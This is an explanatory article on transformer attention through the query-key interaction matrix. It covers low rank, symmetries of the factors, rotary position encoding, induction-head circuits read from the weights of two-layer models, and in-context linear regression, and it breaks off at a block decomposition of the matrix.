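# The query-key interaction matrix and what it shows about in-context learning in trained transformers

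## How queries and keys combine into one interaction matrix

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or, in laboratory tasks, vectors of numbers, and predicts what comes next. Its characteristic component is the attention head, which moves information from one position in the sequence to another. A head first computes a score for each pair of positions using two learned matrices, the query matrix and the key matrix. The score depends on these matrices only through their product, the query-key interaction matrix, so this single matrix can replace both.

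Researchers study the interaction matrix largely because of in-context learning, in which a model uses examples or patterns in the prompt to make a prediction, without any change to its weights. For example, a model that sees three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, will often supply the fourth translation. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, describe this as a shift in learning from slow parameter updates to fast computation inside a fixed network. Since the weights are fixed before the prompt arrives, they must already contain whatever procedure the model applies to the examples. The interaction matrix is one of the few places where researchers can look for that procedure directly.

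### One attention head

The model first turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

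Let $x_i$ be the residual-stream vector at position $i$, in a sequence of $T$ positions. A head has a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$, each with $d_h$ rows and $d$ columns. The number $d_h$ is the head dimension, usually much smaller than $d$. Position $i$ has the query $W_Q x_i$, position $j$ has the key $W_K x_j$, and the score $s_{ij}$ is their dot product. (Real implementations also divide by $\sqrt{d_h}$, a constant that the formulas below leave out.)

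Two steps turn scores into weights. A model that predicts the next token must not use tokens that come later, so the causal mask removes every score with $j > i$. The softmax then exponentiates what remains and divides by the total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

In each row of the resulting table, called the attention pattern, the entries for visible positions are positive, the masked entries are zero, and the row sums to 1. The head uses row $i$ to take a weighted average of what the visible positions contain, multiplies that average by two further matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

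### From two matrices to one

Written out in full, the score is

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = x_i^\top M x_j, \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

The query and key no longer appear in the score, which now contains only two residual-stream vectors with one matrix between them. The score is linear in each vector separately, so it is a bilinear form. It is also the dot product of $x_j$ with $M^\top x_i$, which is a direction in the residual stream. $M$ thus converts the contents of the attending position into a template, and positions that match the template score highly.

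$M$ differs from the score matrix, the $T \times T$ table of all the $s_{ij}$ for one input. $M$ is $d \times d$ and stays fixed after training, while the score matrix is recomputed for every prompt and grows with the prompt's length. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, $M$ is 768 by 768. The score matrix is 10 by 10 for a ten-token prompt and 1,000 by 1,000 for a thousand-token one.

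The name "interaction matrix" comes from papers that build on Elhage and colleagues. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) describes attention through a pair of "interaction matrices", one for queries and keys and one for values and outputs, and *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) keeps the term. Papers that store tokens as rows write the query-key matrix as $W_Q W_K^\top$, while O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, uses the transpose, with the key side first. Anyone comparing two published pictures of such a matrix therefore has to check which axis represents the query.

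Because $M$ passes through a space of only $d_h$ dimensions, its rank is at most $d_h$. O'Desky lists the sizes for fourteen public models, and this limit is severe in all of them. GPT-2 small has $d = 768$ and $d_h = 64$, so its $M$ has 589,824 entries but is the product of two factors with 98,304 entries in total. At least 704 independent directions of the residual stream contribute nothing to the score on either the query or the key side. For Mistral-Small-24B, the dimensions are 5,120 and 128, so the rank is at most 2.5% of full rank. Each head therefore compares positions using only a small part of what the residual stream contains. The low rank is also why working software keeps the two factors separate and $M$ is a tool for analysis. Elhage and colleagues note that multiplying the factors out would be horribly inefficient.

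### A worked example

Let $d = 2$ and $d_h = 1$, with $W_Q = (1, 2)$ and $W_K = (3, -1)$. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 6 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1, as a head dimension of 1 requires. Now take three tokens, $x_1 = (1,0)$, $x_2 = (0,1)$ and $x_3 = (1,1)$. Their queries are 1, 2 and 3. Their keys are 3, −1 and 2. Multiplying each query by each key gives the score matrix

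$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 & 2 \\ 6 & -2 & 4 \\ 9 & -3 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $M$ also gives the entry in row 3, column 1 directly. The product $x_3^\top M$ is $(9, -3)$, and its dot product with $x_1$ is 9.

Position 3 is the last, so the mask lets it attend to all three positions. The softmax of its scores $(9, -3, 6)$ is about $(0.953,\ 0.000006,\ 0.047)$, so a gap of 3 between the two highest scores becomes a ratio of about 20 to 1 between their weights. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so that weight is 1 even though the score is only 3.

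The low rank in this example also limits how the head can order positions. Every row of the score matrix puts the three positions in the same order. A token with a negative query would reverse that order, and no token could produce any other. A head needs a larger dimension to rank positions by one criterion for some tokens and by an unrelated criterion for others.

### Freedom in the factors

The weights of a trained model contain $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and it is tempting to interpret them one at a time. The algebra gives little support for this. Take any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $R$, replace $W_Q$ by $R W_Q$, and replace $W_K$ by $R^{-\top} W_K$, where $R^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose. Then

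$$(R W_Q)^\top (R^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top R^\top R^{-\top} W_K = M.$$

In the worked example, $R$ is a single number. With $R = 10$, the factors become $(10, 20)$ and $(0.3, -0.1)$. The third token's query changes from 3 to 30 and its key from 2 to 0.2, but every score stays the same. With a head dimension of 64, $R$ has 4,096 free entries and can rotate, stretch and mix the 64 coordinates, so a single coordinate of the query, such as the seventeenth, has no meaning of its own.

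Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, apply this to some common measurements. The length of a key vector, the cosine between two keys and the principal components of a set of keys all change under $R$, while the model's outputs do not. Their main example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys based on their cosine similarity. It can discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function. Yao and colleagues propose instead measuring the distance between two keys as the mean squared change in score when one is substituted for the other, which $R$ does not affect. They grant the objection that training produces one particular pair of factors, whose geometry is a fact about that model, but they argue that any broader claim about the geometry requires showing that it recurs across random seeds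 and training runs. That seems fair, and claims about $M$ avoid this particular difficulty.

Unlike its query and key factors, $M$ is generically determined by the function the attention layer computes. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) works out when two sets of attention weights define the same function, and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to models with positional information. If two attention layers give identical outputs on every input, their matrices have full rank, and no two heads in a layer have the same $M$, then the layers contain the same heads, possibly in a different order, and the query and key factors of matching heads differ only by some $R$. Almost all weight settings meet the conditions on rank and distinct heads. Some architectures restrict $R$ further. In grouped-query attention,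 several heads share one key matrix, and *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that all heads in a group must therefore share one $R$.

Different pairs of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ with the same product $M$ train differently, because the gradient depends on how $M$ is factored. For the same reason, training $M$ as a single matrix can give different results from training $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately.

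### What the softmax ignores

Adding the same number $c$ to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential and the total in the denominator by the same factor $e^c$, which cancels. The rows $(9, -3, 6)$ and $(0, -12, -3)$ therefore give identical attention. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that differences between scores fully determine attention. Halving the first row to $(4.5, -1.5, 3)$ keeps the weights in the same order but changes those on the first and third positions from 0.953 and 0.047 to 0.816 and 0.182. The overall size of $M$ therefore controls how sharply a head concentrates its attention.

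One consequence concerns bias terms, the constant vectors $b_Q$ and $b_K$ that many models add to queries and keys. With them the score becomes

$$x_i^\top M x_j + b_Q^\top W_K x_j + (W_Q x_i + b_Q)^\top b_K .$$

The last term does not depend on $j$, so it adds the same amount to every score in a row. The softmax cancels it, and the key bias has no effect. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) proved this in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* and confirmed it in experiments on language modelling, understanding and generation. The query bias remains in the middle term, which changes each key's score by the same amount for every query. Appending a coordinate that always equals 1 to every $x_i$ still lets an analyst fold the biases into a single, enlarged $M$.

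The other consequence is that a score means little on its own. In the worked example, position 3 has a score of 6 with itself but puts under 5% of its attention there, while position 1 has a score of 3 with itself and puts all of its attention there. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe this as a limit of their method for large models. The method breaks a score into parts, but the attention pattern depends on competition among positions, so explaining why a head attended to one position may require knowing why it didn't attend to the others.

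### Tokens, positions and effective matrices

So far nothing in the score depends on where a token stands. The original remedy adds a position vector to each embedding, so that at the first layer $x_i = t_i + p_i$, where $t_i$ depends only on the token and $p_i$ only on the position. O'Desky writes out what happens to the score:

$$x_i^\top M x_j = t_i^\top M t_j + t_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M t_j + p_i^\top M p_j .$$

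| Block | Term | Behaviour it could produce alone |
|---|---|---|
| Token-token | $t_i^\top M t_j$ | A token attends to earlier copies of itself |
| Token-position | $t_i^\top M p_j$ | One kind of token attends to the start of the sequence |
| Position-token | $p_i^\top M t_j$ | Late positions attend to full stops |
| Position-position | $p_i^\top M p_j$ | Every position attends to the one before it |

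If tokens and positions occupy separate coordinates of the residual stream, as an experimenter can arrange in a small model, the four blocks are the four quadrants of $M$. Otherwise, we compute the blocks by multiplying $M$ on both sides by the embeddings. If the columns of $E$ are the token embeddings and the columns of $P$ are the position vectors, the token-token block is $E^\top M E$, with a row and a column for each word in the vocabulary, and the position-position block is $P^\top M P$, with a row and a column for each position. The position-position block has the same shape as the score matrix for a full-length input, but it is fixed after training and is the same for every input.

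Writers commonly call such products "effective interaction matrices", but they use the term loosely. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, for instance, mentions a position-dependent "effective matrix" whose rows and columns are still raw coordinates of the residual stream. The term is more useful when it refers only to $M$ after embeddings, positions, features or earlier layers have been multiplied in, so that its rows and columns stand for things the analyst can name. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They build artificial inputs from known hidden variables, with a matrix $B$ that maps the variables into the attending vector and a matrix $A$ that maps them into the attended vectors. Each entry of the product $G = B^\top W_Q^\top W_K A$ then measures how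 strongly one pair of variables interacts in the score.

Naming the rows and columns makes the matrix readable in principle, but with the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens that Elhage and colleagues used, the token-token matrix of one head still has some 2.5 billion entries. A single entry also has limited meaning, because adding a constant to an entire row doesn't change the attention pattern after the softmax. Elhage and colleagues say that weights for different query vectors are not comparable, and that they know of no clearly right way to normalise them.

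Layer normalisation is a further complication because most models rescale each residual-stream vector, by a factor that depends on the vector, before the head reads it. Rescaling the query only sharpens or flattens a row of the attention pattern, but rescaling the keys can change which position gets the most attention, because the factor differs between positions. Kamath and colleagues replace the normalisation with a linear approximation for the given input. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their equations, on the grounds that it merges into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling.

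In deeper layers the residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier heads, so the expansion has more terms. With a token part, a position part and the output of one earlier head, it has nine. An induction head, which attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, relies on one of the additional terms.

### Rotary encoding: one matrix for each offset

Recent models mostly handle position differently. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) names rotary position embedding as the most common strategy for both standard and grouped-query attention. It adds nothing to the residual stream. It divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and turns every pair through an angle proportional to the position. If $R(i)$ is the rotation at position $i$, the score is

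$$\big(R(i) W_Q x_i\big)^\top \big(R(j) W_K x_j\big) = x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top R(j-i) W_K\, x_j ,$$

since turning back by $i$ and forward by $j$ amounts to turning by $j - i$. In place of one $M$ the head has a family $M_\tau = W_Q^\top R(\tau) W_K$, with a member for each offset $\tau = j - i$.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both the identity and the rotation is 90 degrees per position. If every position holds the vector $(1, 0)$, a position scores 1 with itself, 0 with the position one step back, −1 with the position two steps back, and 1 again at four steps. The scores differ only because the interaction matrix changes with the offset. At an offset of two, it is minus the identity. Real heads rotate different pairs of dimensions at different speeds. In the standard setting, the fastest pair turns by one radian per position and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth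 of that.

The rotations also reduce the freedom in the factors. A change of basis $R$ leaves the scores unchanged only if it commutes with every $R(\tau)$. When all the speeds differ, this allows one scaling and one rotation per pair of coordinates, so a head dimension of 128 has 128 free parameters, down from 16,384. Tran and colleagues show that the older sinusoidal position vectors cause no such reduction, because they only shift the input. Even with the rotations, the geometry of individual keys is not fixed, because, as Yao and colleagues point out, stretching one pair more than another changes lengths and cosines.

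A family of matrices is harder to study than a single one. For the rotary models in his survey, O'Desky reports $M_0$, which strictly describes only the score a position gives itself, although it remains a good approximation over many offsets for pairs of dimensions that rotate slowly. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* keeps $M_0$ fixed and moves the rotation into the token vectors instead. This requires $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to be numerically well behaved, as they were in the three small models tested (GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B). Some other ways of encoding position leave one $M$ that holds at every distance. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to distance, and Gibson and colleagues' simplified transformer adds a learned bias for each offset.

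### The value-output path and linear attention

$M$ governs where a head attends. What the head then does there depends on the product $W_O W_V$, the value-output path, which acts on each attended vector before the result joins the residual stream:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts are separable, and they found an effect of this in small models. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the query-key side links "keep" to "in" and "at", the value-output side links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and no part of the head depends on all three words at once. Two heads with the same $M$ can have opposite effects on the prediction, one promoting the tokens it attends to and the other suppressing them.

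The softmax makes exact analysis difficult, so theorists often remove it. The resulting linear attention uses the scores directly as weights, which may be negative and need not sum to 1. In the worked example, with $W_O W_V$ set to the identity, the third position's output is about $(1.00, 0.05)$ under softmax attention and $9x_1 - 3x_2 + 6x_3 = (15, 3)$ under linear attention. Adding a constant to a row of scores doesn't change the output of softmax attention, but in linear attention it adds a multiple of the summed context to the output.

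*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows how far the simplification can go: it drops the softmax, merges the query and key projections into one parameter matrix and sets the value matrix to the identity, which leaves a single matrix to study. The Kempner Institute's *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* also works with one parameter matrix. The gain is clearest when one rearranges the output. Each score is a number, so it can move to the other side of the vector it multiplies:

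$$\sum_{j \le i} (x_i^\top M x_j)\, W_O W_V x_j = W_O W_V \Big( \sum_{j \le i} x_j x_j^\top \Big) M^\top x_i .$$

The whole context now enters through a single $d \times d$ matrix whose entries are sums of products of coordinates. When each $x_j$ holds an input and its label, this matrix contains the correlations among the inputs and between inputs and labels, the quantities that ordinary least-squares regression uses.

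## Reading an induction head from the weights of a two-layer model

The practice of reading attention through $M$ goes back to 2021, when Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the weights of trained transformers to work out what the models compute. They say that most of the algebra had appeared in earlier papers and that applying it to trained models was new. To keep the number of terms manageable, they trained models with at most two layers, typically with 12 heads per layer and a head dimension of 64. The layers contain only attention heads, without multilayer perceptrons, the blocks of artificial neurons that hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Position vectors enter only when a head computes its queries and keys, so the residual stream contains none, and the equations below omit the position terms.

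### One layer: skip-trigrams

After the last layer, a matrix $U$ (the unembedding) turns each residual-stream vector into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax over the logits gives the model's predicted probabilities for the next token. In a one-layer model, the logits at position $i$ are

$$U t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, U C_h\, t_j, \qquad C_h = W_O^h W_V^h ,$$

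where $t_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $C_h$ is the value-output path of head $h$. The term $U t_i$ depends on the current token alone, so it can represent only bigram statistics, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". Everything the model takes from earlier in the text comes through the heads.

Two tables over the vocabulary then describe each head. The first is the token-token matrix of scores from the previous section, $E^\top M E$, which Elhage and colleagues write as $W_E^\top M W_E$. The second, $U C_h E$, gives the change in every output token's logit if the head puts all its attention on a particular earlier token. Together they describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "a … b c" in which the current token b attends back to a, making c more likely to come next. In one example, the token "K" attends back to "Israel" and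 the head promotes "nes", the next piece of "Knesset". In another, the fragment "R" attends back to "Ralph" and the head promotes "alph", because the tokeniser splits that name in two when no space precedes it.

Most heads in the one-layer models copy. Their value-output path raises the logit of the token they attend to, and their $M$ directs attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads copied significantly, according to an eigenvalue-based measure explained below.

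A small calculation shows the size of the "keep … in bay" error from the previous section. A head's effect on a skip-trigram is a product, $f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$, where $f_1$ is the attention from b to a and $f_2$ is the effect of a on the logit of c. Suppose that full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay", and that "in" puts half its attention on "keep" while "at" puts 0.4 there. The head then adds these amounts:

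| Current token | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| "at" | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The rows are always proportional. Other words in the context compete with "keep" for attention, but this only rescales a row. The bigram term could lower "bay" after "in", but it would do so even in sentences without "keep". The model needs a second head to separate the two idioms. Elhage and colleagues think the error is probably a good tradeoff for the model overall, and they found many similar ones.

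A one-layer model has a more serious limit when a text contains something new, such as a character called Quill Harrow. When "Quill" appears again, a head can attend to "Harrow" only if training happened to give that pair of tokens a high score. The score doesn't depend on whether "Harrow" followed "Quill" earlier in the text, because nothing at the position of "Harrow" records which token came before it.

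### Expanding the scores of a second layer

A second layer removes this limit, because its heads read a residual stream to which the first layer has already added. At position $i$ that stream is

$$x_i = t_i + \sum_h \sum_{k \le i} A^h_{ik}\, C_h\, t_k .$$

Substituting this into $x_i^\top M x_j$, where $M$ now belongs to a head in the second layer, gives

$$t_i^\top M t_j \;+\; \sum_{h,k} A^h_{jk}\, t_i^\top M C_h t_k \;+\; \sum_{h,k} A^h_{ik}\, t_k^\top C_h^\top M t_j \;+\; \sum_{g,h,k,l} A^g_{ik} A^h_{jl}\, t_k^\top C_g^\top M C_h t_l .$$

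Each term follows one path from a pair of tokens to the score. With 12 heads in the first layer, the paths number 13 × 13, or 169:

| Query built from | Key built from | Name | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position's own token | The position's own token | Direct | 1 |
| The position's own token | Output of a first-layer head | Key composition | 12 |
| Output of a first-layer head | The position's own token | Query composition | 12 |
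| Output of a first-layer head | Output of a first-layer head | Both | 144 |

Every path has its own effective interaction matrix. For key composition through head $h$, this matrix is $E^\top M C_h E$, which is also vocabulary-by-vocabulary. The first-layer attention patterns $A^h$ vary with the input and determine which tokens each matrix compares.

Heads can also combine through their values, when a second-layer head copies something that a first-layer head has already moved. The pair then acts like one additional head, with attention pattern $A^{h_2} A^{h_1}$ and value-output path $C_{h_2} C_{h_1}$. Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns in their two-layer model and removed these pairs' contributions from the output, and the loss hardly changed. The important combinations in that model were the ones that changed where heads attend.

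### The induction head step by step

Suppose one first-layer head always attends to the previous token, so that $A_{j,j-1} = 1$. It can do this using positions alone. Writing $C$ for its value-output path, its output at position $j$ is $C\, t_{j-1}$, and its key-composition term shrinks to

$$t_i^\top M C\, t_{j-1} .$$

This term compares the current token with the token before position $j$. If $E^\top M C E$ has large entries on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere, the score is high exactly when the two tokens match, which means that position $j$ comes immediately after an earlier occurrence of the current token. A second-layer head that uses this key, shifted forward by one position, is an induction head.

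A small example shows all the parts. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and a residual stream with six coordinates. Coordinates 1 to 3 identify the token at a position. The previous-token head copies the preceding token's identity into coordinates 4 to 6. The induction head has

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 5I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the 3 × 3 identity, so $M$ compares the current token of the attending position with the stored previous token of the attended position. On the sequence C A B C A, the last position has these scores and weights:

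| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | C | A | B | C | A |
| Stored previous token | C | C | A | B | C |
| Score from position 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention from position 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.974 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Position 1 stores its own token because it can attend only to itself. The final A attends almost entirely to B, which followed the earlier A. If the head's value-output path copies coordinates 1 to 3 to the output, the model predicts B. If A had occurred several times earlier, the head would have split its attention equally among the tokens that followed those occurrences.

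In this example, $E^\top M C E$ is $5I$, while the direct matrix $E^\top M E$ is zero. The head's function is therefore visible only when the earlier head's value-output path is multiplied in. Comparing only raw token embeddings through $M$ would wrongly suggest that the head does nothing.

When an induction head in the trained model finds no match, it attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds little to the prediction. When it finds a match, it can repeat a sequence even if the token pairs in it never occurred in training, because the diagonal of $E^\top M C E$ covers every token.

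Query composition becomes necessary when the current token is hidden. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, studied small attention-only models that fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. Every masked position starts with the same embedding, so that embedding can't be used to find a match. First-layer heads solved this by copying the neighbouring tokens into both the masked position and the candidate positions. In representative induction heads, the largest term in the attention score came from the same first-layer head supplying both the query and the key. The paper's induction score measures the gain in log-probability from having seen the sequence before. It was about 3.6 to 3.9 nats in the two-layer models, and removing the main previous-token head lowered it by 2.1 to 2.5 nats. One-layer models never learned induction.

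### Finding the circuit in trained weights

A trained model has no labelled coordinates, so Elhage and colleagues needed a way to find which heads work together. They measured key composition between a first-layer head and a second-layer head by

$$\frac{\lVert M C \rVert_F}{\lVert M \rVert_F\, \lVert C \rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ratio is large when the first head writes to directions that the second head's keys read. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. The published figure showed a very simple structure, in which a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, composed with several second-layer heads through their keys. No other composition appeared to be significant.

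That figure was wrong and was later corrected. To save time on large low-rank matrices, the software used to produce it moved a factor from one end of the product to the other before taking the norm. This preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues but changes the Frobenius norm. As a result, the software measured how much the induction head's query used the subspace that the previous-token head had written to, rather than composition in general. An induction head needs that overlap, so the error made the induction circuit stand out and hid other connections. In the corrected figure, key composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

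Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, point out that a few directions with large singular values can dominate the corrected measure. Their alternative ignores the size of the weights and measures only the angles between the subspace one head writes to and the subspace the other reads from. In another two-layer attention-only model, it picked out two previous-token heads that fed the strongest induction head. The norm ratio was high for only one of these two connections, and it was also relatively high for many unrelated pairs of heads.

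Neither measure shows whether the head seeks matching tokens or avoids them. Replacing $M$ with $-M$ would make the head avoid them but leave the norm ratio unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore looked at the eigenvalues of $E^\top M C E$. An eigenvector of this matrix is a weighted group of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means that tokens in the group score highly with candidates preceded by members of the same group. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so if they are strongly positive, tokens match themselves on average. The calculation takes little compute, because a 50,000-by-50,000 matrix of rank 64 has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a 64-by-64 matrix.

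They applied the same test to $U C_h E$, where positive eigenvalues indicate copying. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both tests. They argue that this result isn't circular, even though they selected the heads for strong key composition, because strong composition gave no reason to expect positive eigenvalues and the selection didn't involve the value-output path. This seems right, and it makes the eigenvalues' signs better evidence for the mechanism than the norms are.

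### What the weights cannot settle

The authors do not regard positive eigenvalues as proof of matching. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 1 and 2. If this were the matching matrix for a two-token vocabulary, the second token would correctly prefer positions that follow a copy of itself (4 against −3). The first token would prefer positions that follow the other token (2 against −1). This can happen because the eigenvectors aren't orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues also considered the diagonal entries, and how often a token affects itself more than any other token. They thought none of these a fully reliable definition of copying, but the measures broadly agreed with each other and with manual inspection.

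Adding a constant to all of a current token's scores doesn't change its attention weights, so scores can't be compared between current tokens. Such constants can also change the eigenvalues. In the example above, subtracting 10 from every entry of $5I$ leaves every attention weight unchanged, but the eigenvalues go from 5, 5 and 5 to 5, 5 and −25. It is safer to compare each diagonal entry with the other entries in its row.

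Correlated inputs make individual weights hard to interpret, as in ordinary regression. If two tokens nearly always appear together, a head can attend to either with much the same result, and training may put the weight on one or divide it between them. Heads can also substitute for each other. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head whose weight for some token is zero because another head already attends to that token and has the same effect. A zero in the matrix is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the relationship.

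### Tests on behaviour

Repeated random tokens can be used to test for induction heads without interpreting weights. Elhage and colleagues drew tokens uniformly from the vocabulary and repeated the resulting sequence three times, so skip-trigrams and other statistics learned from ordinary text could not help predict the next token. The heads they had identified as induction heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. Researchers now use a version of this test to find induction heads in models of all sizes. For example, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, repeat 50 random tokens and average the attention each head puts on the correct position.

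The test establishes what the heads do, but the textbook account also covers how they do it. In that account, the query and value come from the token embedding alone, and the key comes only from the previous-token head. An Alignment Forum post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tested each claim in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The experimenters kept the inputs that matter under the account and replaced all the others with activations from an unrelated text. They measured the loss on tokens chosen because induction tends to help predict them. Running the two induction heads entirely on the unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and they reported how much of this gap each version of the account recovered.

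| What the induction heads receive from the right text | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Values from token embeddings only | 90% |
| Keys from the previous-token head only | 79% |
| Queries from token embeddings only | 51% |
| All three restrictions together | 35% |

The queries were the weakest part of the account. Several first-layer heads attend mostly to the current token or to earlier copies of it, and so add a transformed version of the token to the residual stream. The induction heads use this version as well as the original. They also use the two tokens before the current one. A revised account that included both effects recovered 86% of the gap. Key composition with a previous-token head was a large part of the mechanism in this model, but the single term $t_i^\top M C\, t_{j-1}$ left most of the induction heads' benefit unexplained.

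### Why the attention pattern misleads

In an induction head's attention pattern, the second A attends to B because it matches the identity of the earlier A, which the previous-token head had copied to B's position. From the pattern alone, a reader could naturally conclude that something about B itself attracted the attention. The previous-token head's pattern looks equally uninformative, since it shows every token attending to the token before it. Elhage and colleagues use this case to argue that attention patterns can be accurate about where information moves and still mislead about why.

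Different mechanisms can also produce the same attention pattern, so the pattern alone can't show which one a model uses. If the residual stream contains position vectors, a first-layer head can attend to the earlier A and copy its position, and a second-layer head can use that position in its query to attend to the next token. This mechanism uses query composition and needs no previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues ruled it out in their models by keeping position vectors out of the residual stream.

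Methods that use gradients to trace a prediction back to the input have a different weakness. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, small changes in that position's score barely affect its attention weight. In the example above, the derivative of B's weight with respect to its score is about 0.026, a tenth of the maximum possible value. Such a method may therefore attribute little of the prediction to B's key, and so to the earlier A that made the match possible.

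The same difficulty arises in production models. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The text was about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", and the later head responded to the mismatch between the two countries. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

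### Larger models

The two-head mechanism recurs in much larger models, but it accounts for only part of how they use context. When Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models with about a billion active parameters, accuracy on a synthetic induction task fell from an already low 1 to 4.8% to between 0 and 0.3%. In one of the models, removing random heads from the same layers also caused a large drop. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found that in Mistral-7B the token after the last occurrence of the current one receives just 1.7% of attention on ordinary prose, excluding attention to the tokens that heads attend to by default. Positions that follow a two-token match receive more than twice as much attention as those that follow a one-token match. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025),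 in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified a separate set of heads that copies whole words by meaning, and Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase when they disabled 32 of the heads that copy token by token. Yin and Steinhardt found that a different type of head, whose output encodes the task, matters most for learning a task from ten examples in the prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest of these task heads did about as little harm as removing heads at random.

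## In-context linear regression and the gradient-descent solution

An induction head copies tokens that the prompt already contains. Many prompts require an output that they don't contain, such as the value of an unfamiliar function at a new point. Garg et al. (*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, 2022) trained standard transformers from scratch on prompts of this kind, each containing input-output pairs from a randomly drawn function. For linear functions, the trained models predicted the output at a new input about as accurately as least squares, the optimal estimator for this problem.

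That result describes behaviour but leaves open what the weights contain. For a single layer of linear attention, the exact answer is known, and most of it is one block of the interaction matrix.

### The task

Each prompt uses a new vector $w$ of $d$ numbers, which the model is not given. The experimenter draws $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a query $x_q$, computes the labels $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, and gives the model the $n$ pairs and the query. The model has to predict $w \cdot x_q$. Training minimises the squared error, averaged over prompts. Because $w$ changes with every prompt, storing a particular $w$ in the weights doesn't help, and the model has to learn a way to estimate $w$ from the examples. The best answer is known, since least squares recovers $w$ exactly when the labels are noise-free and there are at least $d$ independent inputs.

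Most theoretical work puts each pair into a single token, $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and writes the query as $z_q = (x_q, 0)$, with a zero in place of the unknown label. The residual stream then has $d + 1$ coordinates with known meanings, so we can interpret $M$ without multiplying in any embeddings.

### What one layer can compute

Divide $M$ into blocks, with the input coordinates first and the label coordinate last:

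$$M = \begin{pmatrix} A & b \\ c^\top & e \end{pmatrix}.$$

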